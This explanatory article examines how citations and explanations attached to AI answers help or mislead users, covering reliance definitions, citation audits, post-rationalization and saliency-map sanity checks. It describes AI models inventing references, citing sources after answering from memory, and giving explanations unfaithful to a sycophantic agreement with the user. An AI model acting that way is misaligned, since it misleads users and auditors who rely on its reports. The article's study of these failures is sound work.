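# Errors in the explanations and citations that accompany AI answers: how they mislead users and how to test for them

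## What are explanations and citations supposed to do for someone checking an AI answer?

AI chatbots and search tools sometimes give wrong answers, so many of them include something users can check the answer against. Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above the ordinary search results, come with citations, which are links to websites, and a line of small print that reads "AI can make mistakes, so double-check responses." A chatbot may also give an explanation, which sets out the reasons for its answer. Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework*, a guide for teams that build AI products, calls both citations and explanations verification aids, or aids for short.

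The answer is the part of a response that the user has to accept or reject, separate from any explanation or citation that accompanies it. Chatbots often combine an answer and its explanation in one sentence, so separating them takes some care. In "Yes, because Paris hosted in 1900, 1924 and 2024", the answer is "yes" and the rest is an explanation. The distinction matters because explanations and citations come from a fallible system too. The system may link to a page that does not exist or does not support the claim, and its explanation may be false or may misdescribe how it reached the answer.

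### Accepting and rejecting answers

Appropriate reliance means accepting an AI system's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. Liao, in *Facilitating Appropriate Reliance on AI*, defines overreliance as the probability that a user accepts the system's answer given that it is wrong, and underreliance as the probability that a user rejects the answer given that it is right. The conditions matter because someone who accepts every answer from a system that is right nine times in ten will also be right nine times in ten, yet has an overreliance rate of 100%.

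Reliance is a behavior, and it doesn't always match how much a person trusts the system. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* that trust guides the intention to rely, but so does the wish to save time or reduce workload. A programmer who doubts a piece of AI-written code may still paste it in at the end of a long day. People can also rely on AI too little, for example because they overestimate their own ability or remember the system's past errors, and they then miss the benefit of its correct answers.

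These definitions assume that each answer is wholly right or wholly wrong and that somebody knows which. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a review of about 50 papers, note that both assumptions fit generative systems poorly, since much of their output is partly correct. They also discuss a case in which a person is right 60% of the time at some task and an AI system is right 99.999% of the time. Deferring to the system is sensible, but the definition above counts it as a failure on the one occasion in 100,000 when the system errs. One could instead judge users by whether they deferred where the system could be expected to do better than they would. That standard is fair for deciding whether to use a system at all, but it is less useful for judging aids, because an aid is meant to help a user tell a wrong answer from the right ones.

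### The cost of checking

Without an explanation or citation, checking an answer often means doing the work again. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) illustrates this with a maze. If an AI system reports only that there is a path from the entrance to the exit, the user has to solve the maze to check this. If the system also draws the path, the user only has to trace it. Spell checkers help in a similar way, because confirming a flagged mistake is easier than finding it.

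An explanation can be useful without fully verifying the answer. Fok and Weld argue that a drawing of 90% of the path through a maze might reduce the effort of checking enough to help. They also point out that a drawn path allows checking in only one direction. A complete path that crosses no walls proves that the maze has a solution, but a path that crosses a wall proves only that the drawing is wrong, since another route may exist. Other tasks allow no checking at all, for instance when the true outcome is unrelated to the information on the screen.

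For factual questions, a citation can help the way the drawn path does for the maze, because the user can compare a claim with a page instead of searching for one. People seem to want sources they can check. In the surveys and interviews behind *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants reported looking at sources more often than asking for confidence scores, and interviewees described sources as evidence they could inspect themselves. The study concluded that sources alone are not enough, partly because opening and reading them takes effort.

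In Liao's model of reliance, the user estimates a probability *p* that the AI's answer is right and a probability *q* of being right unaided. Being right brings a reward *R* and being wrong brings a loss *L*. Accepting the AI's answer is then worth *pR* − (1 − *p*)*L*, and answering unaided is worth *qR* − (1 − *q*)*L*. The difference is (*p* − *q*)(*R* + *L*), so the user relies on the AI whenever *p* exceeds *q*.

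The model doesn't include the option of checking the answer first, but we can add it. Suppose that checking takes effort *c* and always reveals the right answer. Checking is then worth *R* − *c*, which is better than accepting the answer unchecked when *c* is less than (1 − *p*)(*R* + *L*). As an invented example, suppose the user thinks the answer is 90% likely to be right, and the difference between being right and wrong is worth 20 minutes of their time. Checking is then worthwhile if it takes less than two minutes, which rules out a five-minute search but not a check that a citation has shortened to 30 seconds.

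A citation makes checking faster, but it may also change *p*. If merely seeing a link raises the user's confidence from 90% to 99%, checking is worth only 12 seconds, and even the 30-second check no longer looks worthwhile. The calculation also assumed that a check always reveals the truth, but the material the user checks against may itself be wrong.

How many people do check? In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, a qualitative study from 2025 (*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*),

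In one study, 38% of participants said they always verify what an AI system tells them, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do. People seemed less diligent when their behaviour was recorded in the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026). The rates of hovering over and clicking on references were both below 25% on every platform, and engagement was highest on ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. The gap between the two studies is only weak evidence that people check less than they say, because the participants and tasks differed and a person can check an answer without using its links. Still, any account of what explanations and citations do has to cover users who never open them.

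Microsoft's framework (Passi, Dhanorkar and colleagues, 2025) is intended for products that draw their content from a reliable source, such as a company database or web search results. A team first estimates the risk of overreliance by asking what mistakes the product makes, how hard they are to spot, what harm follows if users accept them, and which users are most exposed, such as people new to their jobs. The framework includes a specific caution about rare mistakes, because users may find them harder to detect. The team then tries to design the product so that users have a realistic picture of what it can do, know when to verify its answers, and can verify them easily.

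Aids belong to the last of these goals. Under the framework, teams should ask whether aids "have reliability issues", such as fabricated sources and inaccurate explanations. Microsoft also warns that many measures against overreliance can backfire. For example, explanations can increase trust even when they are incorrect, and the mere presence of sources can make users trust an answer more. Microsoft recommends usability testing that measures accuracy, time and satisfaction. That is sensible, but if most answers and aids in the test are good, an average over all of them could hide what users do when one is bad.

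### Four combinations

An aid (an explanation or citation) is faulty if it has an error that matters for checking the answer, and sound if it doesn't. Errors in answers and aids may well tend to occur together, since a system that misreads a source can get both the answer and the explanation wrong. But a right answer can come with a faulty aid, and a wrong answer with a sound one, so a study can set up all four combinations as separate conditions.

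One example question is whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. It has, with three Games (1900, 1924 and 2024) to Tokyo's two (1964 and 2020, the latter held in 2021 because of the pandemic). In the table, a user who checks opens the cited page or looks up the statements in the explanation, and a user who does not check reads the answer but does neither.

| Answer | Aid | User who checks | User who does not check |
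|---|---|---|---|
| Right: "Yes, three to two" | Sound: an accurate list of hosts | Accepts a right answer | Accepts a right answer |
| Right: "Yes, three to two" | Faulty: an explanation with 1936 among Paris's Games | May reject a right answer | Accepts a right answer, and may believe the error about 1936 |
| Wrong: "No, two each" | Sound: a link to an accurate list of hosts | Rejects a wrong answer | Accepts a wrong answer |
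| Wrong: "No, two each" | Faulty: a link to a page from before 2024 | Probably accepts a wrong answer | Accepts a wrong answer |

When the answer is right and the list is accurate, checking takes a few seconds and gives the user some justified confidence. But the user can still make a mistake. Tokyo was due to host the 1940 Games, which were cancelled because of war, and some lists of hosts still include them. A hasty reader who counts them will get three Games for each city and reject a right answer.

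The explanation with 1936 in it can mislead a user who checks it. Suppose it gives Paris's Games as 1900, 1924 and 1936, and Tokyo's as 1964 and 2020. Paris's total of three is correct, but Berlin hosted in 1936 and the list leaves out 2024. A user who looks up 1936 and removes it from the list counts two Games for each city and concludes that the answer is wrong. A user who accepts the answer without checking gets the question right. As with the maze drawing that cuts through a wall, a bad argument for a conclusion does not make the conclusion false. To get back to the right answer, the user who found the error has to find a complete list.

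At least one AI product often gives correct answers that its citations don't fully support. In early 2026, the AI startup Oumi ran factual questions from a standard test through Google's AI Overviews. About 91% of the overviews contained the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by the pages they cited. The gap overstates how often faulty support would hinder someone checking the answer, because a single unsupported side remark was enough to fail an overview, even if it didn't matter for that check. Google objected that the test contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for.

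When a wrong answer links to an accurate list, the link exposes the error only to users who open it. They see three dates beside Paris and reject the answer. Others accept "two each", perhaps with more confidence because a link is there. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a New York Times article republished by the Miami Herald, reports a real case. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google's system answered that there was no record of his induction, but it linked correctly to the organisation's website, which listed him among the inductees.

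A page that exists can still support a wrong answer if it is outdated. WorldAtlas' *Cities That Have Hosted Multiple Summer Olympic Games* has a table that lists two Games for Paris (1900 and 1924) and two for Tokyo (1964 and 2020). If an AI cites this page for the claim that Paris has hosted twice, a user who compares the two will find that they match and accept the answer for what seems a good reason, although Paris hosted again in 2024. The 2020 in Tokyo's row makes the table look fairly recent, but the text above it describes the 2016 Games in Rio de Janeiro as still to come.

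Users who open faulty citations may come to doubt the answer. Google's system gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened in May 1986. According to the Miami Herald article, one of the three attached links had no information about the opening, one was inexact, and the third, a Wikipedia page, contained both years. Reading all three would not have proved the answer wrong, but it would have given a user some reason to doubt it.

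An old page can also lead to the right answer by accident. Sportstar's *Which city has hosted the most number of Olympic Games?* (2021) was published two weeks before the Tokyo Games opened. Its table lists Paris with two Games and omits Tokyo, so a user who reads only the table will correctly conclude that Paris is ahead of Tokyo. The text says that Tokyo is about to reach two, which suggests a tie, and then mentions that Paris will host again in 2024.

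## In what ways are citations wrong, and how often?

A citation helps a user check a claim only if the cited work exists, the reference leads to it, the work supports the claim, and the work itself is correct. A citation can fail any of these conditions, and the table gives an example of each error, most of them for the claim that Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics three times.

| Error | Example | What a user who follows it up finds |
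|---|---|---|
| The work does not exist | A reference to a history of the Paris Games that nobody wrote | Nothing, or an error page |
| The link is dead or the details are wrong | A real history of the Games, with the wrong author and year | Nothing at first, though a search may turn up the book |
| The source is off topic | A link to a page about museums in Paris | A page about something else |
| The source is on topic but does not support the claim | A link to a page about the 1924 Games alone | A relevant page without the claim on it |
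| The source contradicts the claim | "Tokyo hosted in 1940", with a link to a page about the cancellation of those Games | Evidence that the claim is wrong |
| The source supports the claim but played no part in producing it | The model wrote "three times" from memory, then found an accurate list of hosts to link to | Confirmation of the claim |
| The source supports the claim but is false or out of date | "Paris has hosted twice", with a link to a list from before 2024 | What looks like confirmation |

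The reference to a book that doesn't exist is a fabricated citation. The pages about museums, the 1924 Games and the 1940 cancellation are real, but they don't support the claims they are cited for.

Some cases are harder to classify. In *Retrieval Augmented Therapy Suggestion for Molecular Tumor Boards*, a study of AI-written suggestions for cancer treatment, a model cited an article whose title began "Long and short enhancers in melanoma cell states". No such article exists, but the cited first author had published one in the cited journal whose title begins "Analysis of long and short enhancers". The study put near misses like this in a separate category. A stricter auditor would have counted this citation as fabricated, although a user who searched for the title would probably have found the right article.

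Dead links are ambiguous, because the page may never have existed or its owner may have taken it down. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) also lists paywalls, timeouts and sites that block automated visitors among the reasons links failed in its audit. A person with a browser could open some of those pages.

A citation error is easy to miss when the linked page is on topic but does not support the claim. In an example from *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), an answer claimed that the James Webb Space Telescope had captured the first direct image of an exoplanet, a planet that orbits another star. The linked NASA page was about the first time researchers had used Webb to confirm an exoplanet. A hurried reader who sees Webb, an exoplanet and the word "first" in both the answer and the page may well think the page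 confirms the claim.

### How the errors arise

A language model can write a reference the way it writes any other text, by repeatedly adding a likely continuation of what came before, without looking anything up. If a user asks for an article on melanoma, the model may produce the surnames of people who study melanoma, a recent year, a title in the style of the field and the name of a journal that publishes such work. Each part fits the parts before it, but nothing ensures that they all belong to one article. If a reference appeared many times in the training data, the most likely continuation is often the real one. A reference to an obscure work is more likely to be a blend of parts that don't belong together.

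Two findings fit this account. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found little overlap between the references the models invented and the fabricated ones already circulating in the scientific literature, so the models were mostly making up new ones. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested research agents (models that can run a series of searches) on biomedical questions. One of them, GLM-5.1, invented citations mainly when it gave registration numbers for clinical trials "based on training knowledge".

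A search tool helps only if the model uses it. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) describes how some AI platforms gave wildly inaccurate answers about the capture of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro when they could have looked up the news. Even when a search returns the right reference, the model often has to retype it. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that a model connected to a database of publications may still corrupt names, titles or identifiers when copying them from the search results.

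Most systems that cite documents use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system first fetches text and the model then writes its answer with that text as input. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* outlines the usual setup, in which developers cut the source texts into short passages and convert each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar content get similar numbers. The system converts the question in the same way and fetches the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. But a passage can be close to a question without containing the answer. For example, a question about how often Paris has hosted the Olympics may bring up a page about the 1924 Games. If the model cites that page anyway, the citation is on topic but doesn't support the answer.

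The search may also fetch a page that is wrong. *Who Are All The Stochastic Parrots Imitating?* (Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense, 2023) gives the example of old documents that name Barack Obama as the current US president.

Even when the model has the right passage, its answer may go beyond what the passage says. It may add a detail from memory, drop a qualification, or join facts from two pages and cite only one of them. Liu and colleagues suspect that unsupported statements are most common when the search finds nothing that answers the question directly. They also found that engines that stuck closely to the wording of their sources tended to cite more accurately. But closely copied answers can be irrelevant. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution, which its citations supported but which did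 not answer the question.

Finally, some systems write the answer first and look for sources afterwards. Even a model that receives the sources first may answer from memory and then cite a source that seems to match. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalization. Suppose a model learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, and it receives one document that states this fact and another that praises Berlin's nightlife. If it answers from memory and cites the first document, the citation supports the claim but misrepresents where the claim came from. If it cites the second because the word "Berlin" appears there, the citation doesn't support the claim either. The paper calls a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

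To look for post-rationalization, researchers tested Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. The model answered questions from Wikipedia passages and cited them. The researchers then took a short phrase for which the model had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage and asked the question again. The phrase alone adds no information about penguins, so it should not lead the model to cite that passage. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was chosen at random, and in 57% when it was one that the model had previously marked as relevant but had not cited.

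The paper's experiment shows that a few matching words can be enough to attract a citation. It doesn't support the abstract's claim that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. That figure is the share of doctored passages that one model cited, under the condition most likely to attract a citation, and not a share of ordinary citations. A relevant passage may also have contributed to the new answer. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the inserted text doesn't change how the model reaches the answer.

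Shaier and colleagues argue that users need a cited source to support the answer, but don't need the citation to be faithful, meaning that the model based its answer on that source. That seems right for the Olympic question, because an accurate list of hosts is equally good evidence whether the model read it before or after writing "three times". The argument is less convincing for disputed questions. If there are respectable pages on both sides, a model that picks an answer and then looks for support will find some whichever answer it picked. A user who opens the link sees a page that agrees and doesn't learn about the pages that disagree. Users who don't open the link may also wrongly assume that the system looked the answer up.

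### Citation recall and citation precision

Auditors often summarize citation quality with citation recall, the share of claims that their citations fully support, and citation precision, the share of citations that support their claim. Liu and colleagues treated each sentence as a claim and counted every statement about the outside world, including obvious ones.

Suppose an answer makes ten claims and has 11 citations, distributed as follows.

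| Claims | Citations attached | Supported claims | Supporting citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | One each, all fully supporting | 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 6 | Two, each supporting half of the claim | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| 7 | One fully supporting, one off topic | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| 8 | One, on topic but not supporting | 0 | 0 of 1 |
| 9 | One, to a page that does not exist | 0 | 0 of 1 |
| 10 | None | 0 | None |
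| Total | 11 citations | 7 of 10 | 8 of 11 |

Recall is 7/10, or 70%, and precision is 8/11, or about 73%. The two citations that each support half of claim 6 count towards precision under a rule that Liu and colleagues adopted. A partly supporting citation counts if the citations together support the whole claim and none of them does so alone. For example, if a sentence claims that cycling improves heart health and lowers cholesterol, and cites one page for each benefit, both citations count because both help the reader.

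A developer can raise precision or recall without helping the user much. Deleting the two bad citations on claims 8 and 9 raises precision to 8/9, or 89%, and saves the user two useless clicks, but the same three claims still lack support. Attaching dozens of pages to every claim could raise recall, because one of the pages may support the claim, but precision would fall sharply and few users would read them all.

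Both numbers also give each claim the same weight. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a user who asked how long a character named Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer has two citations for the fact that *The Choice* is a novel and three for the title, which the user had already typed, but none for the three months the user asked about. Neither number measures truth, since an outdated page can fully support a false claim. Liu and colleagues state that they measured whether readers could verify a statement from its source, not whether it was true.

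### How often citations are wrong

Liu and colleagues applied these measures in February and March 2023. They put 1,450 questions to each of four search engines that write their own answers (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat) and paid 34 people to judge the responses. Recall averaged 51.5% and precision 74.5%. Recall ranged from 11% for YouChat to 69% for Perplexity. Bing Chat had the highest precision (89.5%) but the lowest ratings for helpfulness, while YouChat had the lowest precision and the highest ratings. Four engines are too few to establish a general trade-off between precision and perceived helpfulness, and all of these figures are now out of date.

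Models that write references from memory still invent many of them, and some of these end up in published papers and court filings. *GhostCite* (2026) collected references from 13 models, including nearly 28,000 from DeepSeek, and tried to verify each one. The share that were invalid ranged from 14% for DeepSeek to 95% for Hunyuan. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) gave ten models the same prompts and collected between 3,293 and 9,117 references from each. GPT-5-mini fabricated 11% of its references, and Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated 57%.

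The September 2026 test of 26 models on biomedical references found an even wider range, from 10.2% to 98.4%. Among responses from the five models first released in 2026, 35.3% were fabrications and only 31.8% were right in every bibliographic detail checked. The remaining third presumably includes refusals and real articles with some wrong details. Model size seems to matter, since for every developer with several sizes in the test, the smallest model produced the fewest verifiable references.

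Five popular chatbots did poorly on health questions in an audit published in BMJ Open. In February 2025, researchers asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok 50 questions on subjects that attract misinformation, such as stem cells and nutrition, and two experts rated the 250 responses. On the closed-ended questions, the chatbots supplied about 81% of the references requested, according to Daily Sabah's *Popular AI chatbots often give problematic health advice*. The references had a median completeness score of 40%, and HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics* (2026) reports that no chatbot produced a fully accurate list.

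Agents that look up their sources can cite far fewer nonexistent ones. *OpenBioRQ* checked 4,863 citations and found that only about 35, or 0.7%, had invented identifiers. GLM-5.1 had a much higher rate, about 15%, but this hardly affects the total because the model can have supplied at most about 5% of the citations. However, 15.9% of the citations to real records cited a record that did not support the claim. An audit that checked only whether the records existed would have passed more than 99% of the citations, even though about one in six was either invented or did not support the claim.

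Looking things up doesn't always have this effect. *GhostCite* found no consistent change in the share of invalid citations when models could search online. One possible reason for the difference is that biomedical papers and trials have standard identifiers, which an agent can copy straight from a database. For web addresses, however, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that commercial systems made up 3% to 13% of the ones they gave.

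Another audit checked whether cited pages existed and supported the claims. Researchers asked the paid versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok 100 questions on contested political subjects and requested sources each time. Zakon.kz's *ИИ-чатботы ошибаются и выдумывают источники*, a Kazakh news article, reports the results second-hand, based on a Fox News report. Of 419 links, 46% worked and supported the claim, ranging from 32% for Grok to 57% for ChatGPT. Another 104 links, or 25%, led to pages that did not exist. Roughly 29% had some other fault, presumably in most cases a real page that did not support the claim.

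In May 2026, Onweller and colleagues at the accounting firm PwC published an audit of the citations in longer research reports. They gave 14 models a search tool and 130 research questions, then scored each citation on whether the link worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the claim. A language model judged the last two, and the researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgments on support. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic. The share of citations that supported their claim was much lower, from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. A user who opens a link and only glances at the page will therefore often be wrongly reassured.

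More searching made the citations worse in a follow-up test. Onweller and colleagues varied how many tool calls, such as searches, two of the models could make. As the limit rose from two to 150, the share of citations that supported their claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic. The researchers' explanation is that a model with more passages to combine is more likely to mix up which fact came from where, which is plausible but untested. The high starting figures may rest on small samples, because a report based on two tool calls can't cite many pages.

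Other tests of research agents have given higher scores. The 2026 study of fabricated web addresses mentions two. In FACT, 78% of the citations from OpenAI Deep Research and 94% of those from Claude with search supported their claims. In DRACO, a set of 100 tasks from real use of Perplexity in ten fields, including medicine and law, the best system reached 65% on citation quality. Citation quality and factual accuracy were the two weakest areas.

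In one of the best-known tests of news citations, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism took ten articles from each of 20 publishers in February 2025. They gave an excerpt from each article to eight AI search tools, asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address, and graded all 1,600 responses by hand. According to *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, the Columbia Journalism Review's report on the test, over 60% of the responses were incorrect. Perplexity got 37% wrong. Grok 3 got 94% wrong, and 154 of its 200 responses included a citation that led to an error page. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, but only 15 of its responses expressed doubt.

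These are poor results for a task that an ordinary search engine can do. The researchers had picked excerpts for which Google returned the original article among its first three results. But few people use chatbots to identify excerpts, and some publishers had blocked some of the tools from reading their sites. The test is therefore better evidence of whether these tools detect when they can't find a source than of how accurate the links in everyday answers are.

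*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, tested something closer to everyday use. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 responses by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news. Almost half of the responses had at least one significant problem, and 31% had serious sourcing problems, which The Sofia Globe's *Study: AI assistants misrepresent news content 45% of the time* describes as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions. Gemini accounted for much of this. According to ASIS, an association for security professionals, 72% of its responses had a significant sourcing problem, compared with less than 25% for each of the others.

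### Why rates from different audits cannot be compared

Audits of Google's AI Overviews can give very different results depending on whether they count individual claims or whole overviews. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) reports on an audit in which one claim in nine lacked support from its source. Oumi's 39% was the share of whole overviews that were both correct and fully supported. Google's product looks fairly good in the first audit and bad in the second, but the results may be compatible. Suppose that an overview makes eight claims, each with an independent eight-in-nine chance of support. The chance that all eight are supported is then (8/9)<sup>8</sup>, or about 39%. The close match is a coincidence, since the number of claims is invented and Oumi also required the answer to be correct. But the calculation shows how a modest error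 rate per claim can become a high one per answer.

Audits also differ in what they count as an error. *GhostCite* checked whether references were valid, a test that a real paper can pass even if it has nothing to do with the claim. The EBU also counted responses with no source as errors, which citation precision ignores. Onweller and colleagues failed a citation if the page contradicted the claim, did not mention it, or left the judge uncertain. They also treated a link at the end of a passage as a citation for every preceding sentence without its own link, so a link meant for one sentence could produce several failures.

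Results also depend on how auditors count broken links and refusals. If 72 of 100 citations support their claims and ten have dead links, the score is 72% when the dead links count as failures and 80% when they are left out. In the test of 26 models, Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate across all responses, but it gave a reference only about half the time. If a model declines 50 of 100 requests and invents ten of the 50 references it gives, its fabrication rate is 10% per request and 20% per reference. A user deciding whether to believe a reference needs the rate per reference.

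Results also depend on the type of question. In the 2023 audit, average recall was 63% for questions with a short factual answer and 44% for open-ended essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. Settings can matter more than the choice of model. Changing only GPT-5.4's search limit moved its score by 62 percentage points, while the 11 leading models in the main test differed by up to 38 points.

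Models also change between audits, sometimes under the same name. DeepSeek's rate was 14% in *GhostCite* and 29% in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, which tested version 3.1. There is no way to tell how much of the gap comes from the version, the prompts or the checking. Even an exact rerun would produce different references because the models generate text partly at random, as *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* notes in discussing a test in neurocritical care.

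Comparisons within one audit are safer, because every system answers the same questions and the same judges assess the answers. Repeating a test gives better evidence of change over time than comparing results from different tests. Among these audits, the closest to a repeat is the EBU's follow-up to an earlier BBC study. In February 2025 the BBC reported that 51% of responses to questions about its own news had a significant problem of some kind. The comparable figure in the EBU study that October was 37%.

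## In what ways can an explanation be wrong?

An explanation can be wrong in two ways. It is inaccurate if its statements about the world are false or its reasoning is faulty, and it is unfaithful if it misdescribes what led the model to its answer.

*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) separates two questions that a rejected loan applicant might ask, "why did the system deny me credit" and "why am I not credit-worthy". The first is about the bank's model and the second is about the applicant. The answers can differ because a model can predict well from something that is only correlated with the real cause. Suppose a bank's model relies on postcodes because people in some postcodes have repaid less often. "Your postcode" then correctly answers the first question but not the second, because moving house wouldn't make the applicant better at repaying a loan.

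### Neither failure implies the other

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo, and adds "I'm fairly sure it has". The model correctly answers "yes" and lists the years in which each city hosted. The list may contain errors, and the model may have reached its answer by agreeing with the user rather than by counting the years.

| Explanation | What the model writes | What led it to "yes" |
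|---|---|---|
| Accurate and faithful | Paris in 1900, 1924 and 2024; Tokyo in 1964 and 2020 | It counted these Games |
| Accurate but unfaithful | The same list | The user's remark |
| Inaccurate but faithful | The same list, with 1936 in place of 2024 | It counted these Games |
| Inaccurate and unfaithful | The same list, with 1936 in place of 2024 | The user's remark |

A user asking about the Olympics needs an accurate explanation. A correct list, like a citation, is good evidence regardless of how the model reached its answer.

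An auditor, who examines whether the model is fit for use, needs a faithful explanation. The list that includes 1936 is useful to an auditor if the model really counted from it, because it reveals a specific mistake that will probably affect other answers about the Olympics. The correct list is misleading if the model was just agreeing with the user, because it hides that the model might have answered "no" to a user who leaned the other way.

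Faithfulness can also matter to the first user if they can't check the list. They then have to treat the answer itself as evidence, which it isn't if it only repeats their own opinion.

An explanation can also be accurate and faithful but unhelpful. Martens and colleagues give the examples of a rejected applicant who receives a list of every feature in the bank's data, most of which had no effect on the decision, and another who receives a chart that only a data scientist could read.

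A language model gets facts wrong in an explanation for the same reasons as in an answer, such as gaps in its training data or mistakes in its reasoning. A user can catch these errors by looking up the facts. Unfaithfulness is harder to detect because nobody can look up what led a model to its answer. Researchers test for it instead, using methods that depend on the kind of explanation.

### Highlighted input features

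Some systems highlight the parts of the input that supposedly mattered most, such as the words in a review or the pixels in a scan. One simple method computes the highlights from the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. If a model computes 3*x*<sub>1</sub> + 0.1*x*<sub>2</sub>, the gradient is 3 for the first input and 0.1 for the second, so the first gets the brighter highlight. Other methods adjust the gradient to get a cleaner picture. Guided backpropagation, for example, sets negative values to zero as it works backwards through the network.

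The highlights come from a separate calculation that may describe the model badly. Martens and colleagues note that SHAP, a popular method that divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs, can pick out different "important" features when it runs twice on the same case, because it relies on random sampling. Highlights can also look convincing for the wrong reason. Software that finds edges in photos would trace a bird's outline without any model. Highlights that trace the same outline therefore don't show that a model used the bird to label the photo, though most people will assume that it did.

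*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a randomisation test to catch this. The tester computes the highlights for a trained model, replaces the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) with random ones, and computes the highlights again. The randomised model can no longer recognise birds, so highlights that describe the model should change. In the example above, changing the weights from 3 and 0.1 to 0.2 and 2 moves the bright highlight from the first input to the second. If the highlights stay the same, they depend on the picture and not on what the model learned.

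Plain gradients passed the test, but guided backpropagation failed. Its highlights hardly changed even when the whole network was randomized, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector. Some methods gave mixed results, including integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. The outline of the bird stayed visible, but the highlights no longer distinguished pixels that counted for the label from pixels that counted against it, a change that a viewer could easily have missed.

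Adebayo and colleagues also ran a version in which they trained a new model on data with shuffled labels. If the highlights on a CT scan look the same when a model is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the highlights don't show how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

Some methods still do badly on the randomisation test. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) scrambled the last three feed-forward layers of an image model. The order in which a method called SplitLRP ranked the pixels barely changed, with a rank correlation of about 1.00 between the rankings before and after.

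Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise two objections to ranking methods by this test. One is that a map of random noise gets an excellent score although it describes nothing, because it looks completely different each time.

The other objection is that good highlights should sometimes stay similar after a network is scrambled. Testers usually scramble the weights starting from the output end, so the layers near the input change last. If those layers don't respond to the grass in a photo, later layers can't either, so the grass should be dark in the highlights both before and after the later layers are scrambled. Some networks also have connections that carry a signal past a layer, so scrambling that layer may hardly affect the output.

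The test's results also depend on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), guided backpropagation passed a modified version of the test that used specially built images.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the randomisation checks as necessary but not sufficient. The noise example supports "not sufficient". Given the objection about the grass, "necessary" seems too strong for a test that scrambles only some of the layers. But if randomising the whole network changes its output and not the highlights, it's hard to see how the highlights could be describing the model.

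Another kind of test removes the highlighted parts of the input and measures how much the prediction changes. When Binder and colleagues did this by blurring patches of the image, guided backpropagation did better than plain gradients, although it does worse on the randomisation test. So the choice of test can decide which method looks more faithful.

Removal tests have a problem too, because their results depend on how the tester removes parts of the input. *ICE* (2026) applied them to language models and compared the highlighted words with words chosen at random. In 18 of 56 English test configurations, the highlights were "anti-faithful", meaning they did worse than the random words. Changing the removal method could move the score by up to 44 percentage points.

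Researchers who build the data themselves can compare the highlights with the part of the input that determines the right answer. This avoids removing any of the input, but *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can be accurate on such data without using the feature the researchers intended. In that case, highlights that miss the intended feature may be faithful.

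### Justifications written after the answer

If a user asks "why?" after a chatbot has answered, the model writes its justification with the answer already in its input. The justification can't have influenced the answer and, like a citation found afterwards, it will probably support the answer whether or not the answer is right.

Researchers can produce such justifications on purpose. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) gave a model the correct answer to a question and asked for "clear, convincing step-by-step reasoning that leads to this answer". For comparison, it also had the model solve questions without help and kept the correct solutions. Both procedures produce worked solutions that end in the right answer, and a reader may not be able to tell them apart from the text alone.

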